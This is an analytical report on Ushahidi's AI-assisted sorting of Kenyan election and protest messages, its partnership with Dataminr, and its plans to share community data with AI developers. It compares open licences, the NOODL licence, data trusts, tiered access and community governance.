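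The paper checks the quality of sorting against an Ushahidi expert's labels for 500 of the election reports. Volunteers had chosen the same topic as the expert about 50% of the time, and the best model, Meta's Llama 3.1, about 55%. But when every topic counted equally, the volunteers scored 48.6 out of 100 and the model 39.7, because it did badly on rare topics. It correctly identified none of the reports about polling station administration, which can be the most urgent, such as a message that a school had no voting materials or officials. The paper also offers little evidence about African languages, because 98% of the reports were in English, including some that mixed in Swahili.

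The models' accuracy on tweets from the June 2024 protests is unknown. Meta released Llama 3.1 only in late July, so Ushahidi must have used something else at the protests' peak. The number of tweets also overstates the number of separate messages. Nendo, a Kenyan research firm, counted about 25 million posts on X between 12 June and 1 July. Only 2.8%, or about 700,000, were original, according to Global Voices' *How Kenyans are using AI during protests* (2025). In July, Lungati told Dataminr that Ushahidi was using the models to follow Kenyan politics in real time but had not yet published any reports on this. It is unclear what the analysis found or who acted on it.

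Protesters had posted these tweets publicly but had not sent them to Ushahidi, which usually works with reports that people choose to submit. Using the tweets fits poorly with Lungati's view that people should have a say in how others use their data. There was also a serious risk to protesters, because police could misuse a tool that sorts and locates protest messages. ACLED, which tracks political violence, noted that rights groups accused Kenyan security forces of unlawful arrests and enforced disappearances of activists.

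Dataminr has a record of sending US police information about protests. The Intercept's *Police Surveilled George Floyd Protests With Help From Twitter-Affiliated Startup Dataminr* (2020) used internal documents and police emails to show that the company had passed on the locations of Black Lives Matter protests, including peaceful ones. Los Angeles police denied using Dataminr for those protests, but L.A. Taco, a local news site, later obtained hundreds of emails that contradicted this.

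Dataminr continued this practice, alerting Los Angeles police to more than 50 protests from October 2023 to April 2024, at least a dozen of them in advance. The Intercept (2025) found this in emails it obtained through a public records request. Most of the protests it described concerned the war in Gaza. At least once, a Dataminr employee personally emailed officers about a planned protest. It is unclear whether the police acted on the alerts. Dataminr chose Ushahidi as a partner during the same period.

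Dataminr did not respond to the 2025 findings. In 2020 it denied that this was surveillance, arguing that it sent news alerts based on public posts and banned customers from using its product for surveillance. Jessie End, a Dataminr vice-president, similarly said in the July 2024 interview with Lungati that the system detects events and ignores people's personal lives. But a protest is an event, and police who learn its time and place can find the people who attend. End addressed the tracking of individuals but not the main concern in The Intercept's reporting.

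There is no evidence that Dataminr gave any police force data from Ushahidi or information about Kenyan protesters. The partnership brought benefits, and Ushahidi had few affordable alternatives. Still, Dataminr did not explain in either of its 2024 accounts of the project whether it could see, keep or reuse the messages that the models processed. Ushahidi appears never to have responded publicly to the reporting on Dataminr's police work. Nobody raised the partnership in Nairobi either, although Buolamwini spoke at length about police surveillance. That December, Dataminr (2025) announced that the two organisations had extended their work to disaster preparedness and climate.

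## Ushahidi's plan to share community data with AI developers

Ushahidi's software has helped collect people's own accounts of their lives, many of them African. Lungati says AI developers lack this kind of data, and in her Oxford essay she asks whether Ushahidi should open its datasets to improve AI. She has spent years in the open-source and open-data movements, and her instinct "was, and still is, yes". But some of the reports describe violence or failures of government, and releasing them could endanger the people who sent them. Companies could also profit from the data and give nothing back. She calls this a paradox, because fairer AI needs more representative data, but collecting and sharing that data can deepen exploitation.

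Ushahidi's older data may help less with African languages than Lungati hopes, since nearly all the reports from Kenya's 2022 election were in English. Those reports are probably more valuable for what they describe. The newer voice notes from Distant Voices should help more with African languages.

### From knowledge hub to data commons

In March 2024 Lungati described an early version of the idea to the Open Knowledge Foundation as a "federated knowledge hub". In computing, "federated" usually means that several holders connect their data while each keeps control of its own. This would suit Ushahidi, whose deployers own the data they collect. In Nairobi in October 2025, she spoke of using 17 years of community data to represent people in AI models. She also raised data sovereignty as an open question, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's transcript. The essay, which cites a Creative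 Commons post of 12 February 2026, calls the plan a data commons and makes it part of Distant Voices.

The purposes of the commons are to improve AI systems and to learn from many projects at once. Lungati told Green that people ask Ushahidi what it is seeing across a region on an issue such as governance, so that they can decide where to spend money. Ushahidi could answer by analysing the data itself and publishing the results. An AI developer usually needs the messages themselves, and sharing those is much riskier. Lungati treats the two purposes as one project, but Ushahidi could start with the analysis, which is safer.

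Ushahidi would also need permission from deployers, and some old projects may have nobody left to ask. A deployer's permission does not amount to consent from the people who submitted reports, and someone who texted a report to a map in 2010 could hardly have agreed to AI training.

Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues write in *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (2021) that the people who share a data commons also govern it together. Pooling the datasets would therefore create a data commons only if the contributors helped to run the pool.

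### "Data is destiny"

Lungati takes this phrase from Joy Buolamwini, who used it at the Nairobi screening. She prefers it to "data is the new oil" because AI now influences policing, medical diagnosis and jobs, so the data behind it can affect what happens to people. She asks who gets to shape that destiny. She is concerned about people missing from the data and about people in it who have no say over its use. Hospital patients, for example, hand over a lot of information without knowing what rights they have over it.

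The phrase is a slight exaggeration, since a hospital or police force still chooses whether to use an AI system. Better representation can also hurt the people represented. For example, police could use a model that works well in Luo to sort through protesters' messages.

All Tech Is Human put "data equity" in the title of its report on her 2024 livestream. Lungati does not use the term in the essay, but she effectively defines it when she asks how to share data in ways that "preserve agency, protect people, and ensure value flows back". These aims can conflict. For example, removing names, places and voices protects people but makes the data less valuable to a developer who might pay for it.

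### Why an ordinary open licence is not enough

With CC0, one of several open licences from Creative Commons, owners give up all the rights they can. CC BY requires credit, and CC BY-SA also requires anyone who shares a changed version to use the same licence. Under all three, a company can train a product on a Luo dataset and sell it to Luo speakers without contacting them. CC BY-NC forbids commercial use by a startup in Kisumu as well as by Google, and still gives the community nothing in return.

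These licences also do little to keep people safe. They mainly cover copyright, so they do not stop anyone from using a report to find the person who sent it. They are irrevocable, so a community that regrets sharing its data cannot withdraw permission. Developers may not need a licence where the law lets them train AI on published material.

Creative Commons accepts much of this criticism. Its post *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* (2026) acknowledges that its licences cannot, by design, prevent extractive reuse. It adds that research funders often require CC BY or CC0, which leaves communities little choice. The post thanks members of the board, which Lungati chairs, for convening the discussions behind it, but does not name her. It proposes no new licence and leaves open whether Creative Commons should back alternatives that communities write.

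Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, illustrate the problem with an invented story. Four African researchers and their collaborators build a dataset in 20 languages, and their funder releases it under CC0. A technology giant turns it into a translation tool that local schools cannot afford. The story draws on conversations with African data scientists, but the article names no real company that did this, so it is unclear how common the problem is. (Another of its stories features a computer scientist called Lungati, a fictional man.)

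Okorie and Omino base their legal argument on *Blind SA*, in which South Africa's Constitutional Court found that copyright law could not treat people with visual disabilities as if they had the same access to books as everyone else. They argue that an open licence makes a similar mistake when it treats a Nairobi researcher like a company with huge computing power. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the court removed a barrier for people at a disadvantage, while Okorie and Omino want to add one for people with an advantage.

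### The NOODL licence

Their answer is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), which they developed with other African researchers and launched in Dakar in September 2024, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*. Mozilla and Meta helped fund the work, although companies like Meta would have to pay under the licence.

The table compares NOODL with CC BY-SA, the ordinary licence it most resembles. The table is based mainly on CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, which summarises NOODL's clauses.

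| Clause | CC BY-SA | NOODL |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Anyone, on the same terms | Anyone, on terms that depend on their country |
| Price | Free | Free in developing countries; elsewhere, payment or another benefit before use |
| Credit | Required | Required |
| Changed versions | Same or compatible licence | Same or compatible licence |
| Sharing across borders | No limit | Users in developing countries must check a recipient's location before sharing outside them |
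| Breach | Rights end, but return if the user fixes it within 30 days | The same |
| Change in a country's status | No effect | Free terms end when a country stops counting as developing, with five years to adjust |

Tarkowski (2026) explains in *NOODL* that a developing country here means any country the World Bank does not class as high-income. The benefit can be money, access to computers or a share in the work. The licence lets whoever provides the dataset choose, and the licence's creators want the community to decide. They also offer a "split sheet" on which contributors record at the start who did what and what percentage each contributed.

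It is less clear whether African developers may sell what they build. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may use the data commercially only outside those countries, so they could not sell to their own communities. The same restriction appears in CIPIT's summary. But Tarkowski, who analysed the licence for Mozilla, finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. A Kenyan startup would need this settled before building a Luo product for Kenyans.

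NOODL is also a poor fit for some of Ushahidi's data. It was designed for language datasets, and its terms have data providers promise not to use their own privacy rights to block permitted uses. The permission is irrevocable, as with Creative Commons. These terms may be acceptable for someone who records sentences for a language dataset, but not for a witness who reports violence.

The first dataset under NOODL was Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam*, a late-2025 collection of speech in Luo, Lungati's family language. Community representatives helped choose the licence. A second dataset already existed when Tarkowski described NOODL in April 2026 as a licence with only one. This was Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026), which offers over 350 clips from radio stations in northern Uganda. The clips so far are in English, with Acholi and other languages to follow. Amara Hub says they are for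 research and non-commercial use, which adds to the uncertainty over what NOODL permits.

### Objections to NOODL

Some advocates of openness complain that NOODL closes off data that everyone should be able to use. Omino replies that communities do want to share, but "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them". Tarkowski points out that programmers tightened free-software licences long ago, when companies found ways to benefit from shared code without sharing their own changes. Creative Commons also provides a precedent, having once offered a licence for use only in developing nations, as the licence text on ScanCode LicenseDB shows.

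These are good reasons to want such a licence, but the critics are right that it is less open. A company in a rich country must first contact the data's owners and agree on a benefit, a step that open licences exist to avoid. Tarkowski sees this step as an advantage because it forces companies to deal with the community.

It could also lead companies to skip the data, which would keep ChatGPT worse at Luo and hurt the Luo speakers who use it. Tarkowski responds that fully open data lets large companies take the market before local developers can build anything. Both arguments are plausible, but they concern different people. Who made a chatbot matters a great deal to a local startup but may not matter to a farmer who wants one that works.

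Enforcement is NOODL's most serious problem. Okorie and Omino admit that once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace people who break the licence's terms, let alone take them to court. They propose that governments set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's data. The licence's creators also hope that outreach will encourage compliance. Neither would help much against a company that keeps its training data secret. For now, NOODL mostly constrains universities, cautious companies and others willing to follow it.

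Dividing countries by income also causes problems. China is not a high-income country, so Alibaba gets the free terms while a small charity in Portugal has to offer a benefit. Lelapa AI's Esethu licence, which NOODL inspired, instead distinguishes Africa from everywhere else. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a collection of isiXhosa speech. This distinction puts Alibaba in the same category as Google, but it puts a university in Bolivia there too.

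### The Oxford workshop

Lungati took these questions to a workshop in Oxford in April 2026, on the sidelines of the Skoll World Forum, a gathering on social enterprise. The event page, Ushahidi's *Data is Destiny* (2026), describes a small working session and listed 39 people as going. Lungati said the organisers aimed to represent five groups:

- local communities
- funders and policymakers
- data stewards, such as Ushahidi, who collect and look after data
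- AI researchers and developers
- lawyers

In the first of three exercises, participants named their three main issues and one core concern. Trust and accountability were the strongest themes, and many participants asked how anyone would enforce the rules and who would hold power. In the second exercise, they compared five existing models for sharing data, four of which Lungati named: Creative Commons licences, a data trust, tiered access and community governance. The fifth does not appear in her account or on Ushahidi's event pages. NOODL is an obvious candidate, but that is a guess. Lungati did not describe the third exercise, though the organisers had planned for participants to write principles together around a real case.

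Lungati expected most groups to favour community governance and was "shocked" when they did not. She found "more questions than answers, and little convergence". People leaned towards having an individual they trusted hold the data for them, though she stressed that she was not presenting this as the solution. She also noticed a lot of mistrust. Developers worried that some governance models would block access to data they needed, and lawyers did not know how to enforce them.

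Ushahidi later gave a firmer account in *Data is Destiny* (2026), its page advertising a second session. It described a "clear" signal from Oxford that "none of the existing models adequately protect community interests", including approaches Ushahidi itself had used for years.

The two accounts can both be true, since people may agree that every option is flawed and still disagree about what to do. But the page leaves out the preference for a trusted holder, an arrangement close to a data trust, which is one of the models described there as inadequate. Lungati also said that different models might suit different types of data. Her account is probably more reliable, because she gave it within days of the workshop, whereas the page was written to promote the next workshop. Neither account includes a vote or notes from the groups.

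The result is also weak evidence of what communities want. Lungati mentioned people who work closely with local communities, but it is unclear whether anyone who had sent a report to Ushahidi attended. She wondered afterwards whether the people affected are missing from these debates. Ushahidi invited community representatives to the second session and planned to ask them what they consider protection.

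### One voice note under four models

Suppose Akinyi, an invented resident of Siaya County, leaves a voice note in Luo saying that the river has cut the road to the clinic and that her neighbours, whom she names, are stuck on a roof. The county, which runs the project, sends help. What happens to the recording afterwards depends on the model.

Under an **open licence**, the county decides only once, when it publishes the recording. Anyone can then use it, including a company building Luo speech recognition, a flood researcher or a scammer who wants to clone Akinyi's voice. She might be credited, which would reveal her name, and speech recognition on her phone might work better for her. Under NOODL, a company from a rich country would have to provide a benefit before using the recording, but the recording would be just as public.

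In a **data trust**, a trustee judges each request and has a duty to act in the speakers' interests. The trustee could turn away the scammer, charge the speech company and spend the fee on flood warnings in Siaya. Akinyi doesn't have to read contracts, but she depends on the trustee's judgement and on someone having the power to replace a bad trustee. Ushahidi would be an awkward trustee because it wants to use the data for its own models.

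**Tiered access** means that the data's steward decides how much each kind of user can see. In the version Lungati described, outsiders get insights but none of the underlying details. They might learn that 40 people reported floods on that road, while Akinyi's voice and her neighbours' names stay private. Akinyi may benefit from better planning, but training a speech model requires recordings, so this version would do little to improve AI in Luo. A further tier could let approved researchers work with recordings on a secure computer.

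With **community governance**, residents or their representatives set the rules. They might let a Kenyan university use the recordings for free but ask a foreign company for a transcription tool in return. This option gives Akinyi the most say, but meetings take time and money, and local leaders may dominate them. It is also unclear who counts as the community. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* summarises a panel where Omino distinguished the people who preserve a language from those who create a dataset in it. Akinyi belongs to both groups, but most Luo speakers never sent Ushahidi anything.

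Each person would receive little cash. If a developer paid a hypothetical $100,000 for the 103,000 submissions from Siaya, each submission would earn about 97 cents. A shared benefit, such as a free Luo transcription tool, would probably be worth more. Akinyi's control would also be limited under every model, because deleting her recording from the pool would not remove what an AI system had already learned from it.

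Ushahidi could combine several models for sharing data. A licence sets out what users may do, a trust settles who holds the data, tiers limit what each user sees, and community governance determines who makes the rules. For example, a trust could offer tiered access under rules that residents approve, with a licence for each user. These different functions may partly explain why the Oxford groups struggled to agree on one model. Combining them would need staff and money, however, and would be fairly new to Kenya. In an undated study, the Mozilla Foundation reported that data commons and cooperatives had seen little uptake there.

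### The later workshops, the summit and the white paper

The Oxford workshop was meant to be the first of four. In the second, on Zoom, Ushahidi planned to design ways to ask vulnerable people with poor internet access for consent, and to sort data by type and sensitivity. Sorting would help with Akinyi's message, since a report of a blocked road needs less protection than the names of people trapped nearby. The series was meant to produce draft rules for the commons, which Ushahidi and the Institute for Ethics in AI planned to publish as a white paper in October 2026. Lungati also hoped to hold a Data Commons Summit that month, possibly in Oxford.

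As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of the white paper, the summit or any of the later workshops having happened. The podcast page for Lungati and Green went up on 28 August, but they recorded the conversation in April, so it does not show whether the October plans still stood. The workshops may have gone ahead privately, and the paper may be late. Ushahidi does not appear to have published any draft rules or announced who would hold the data.
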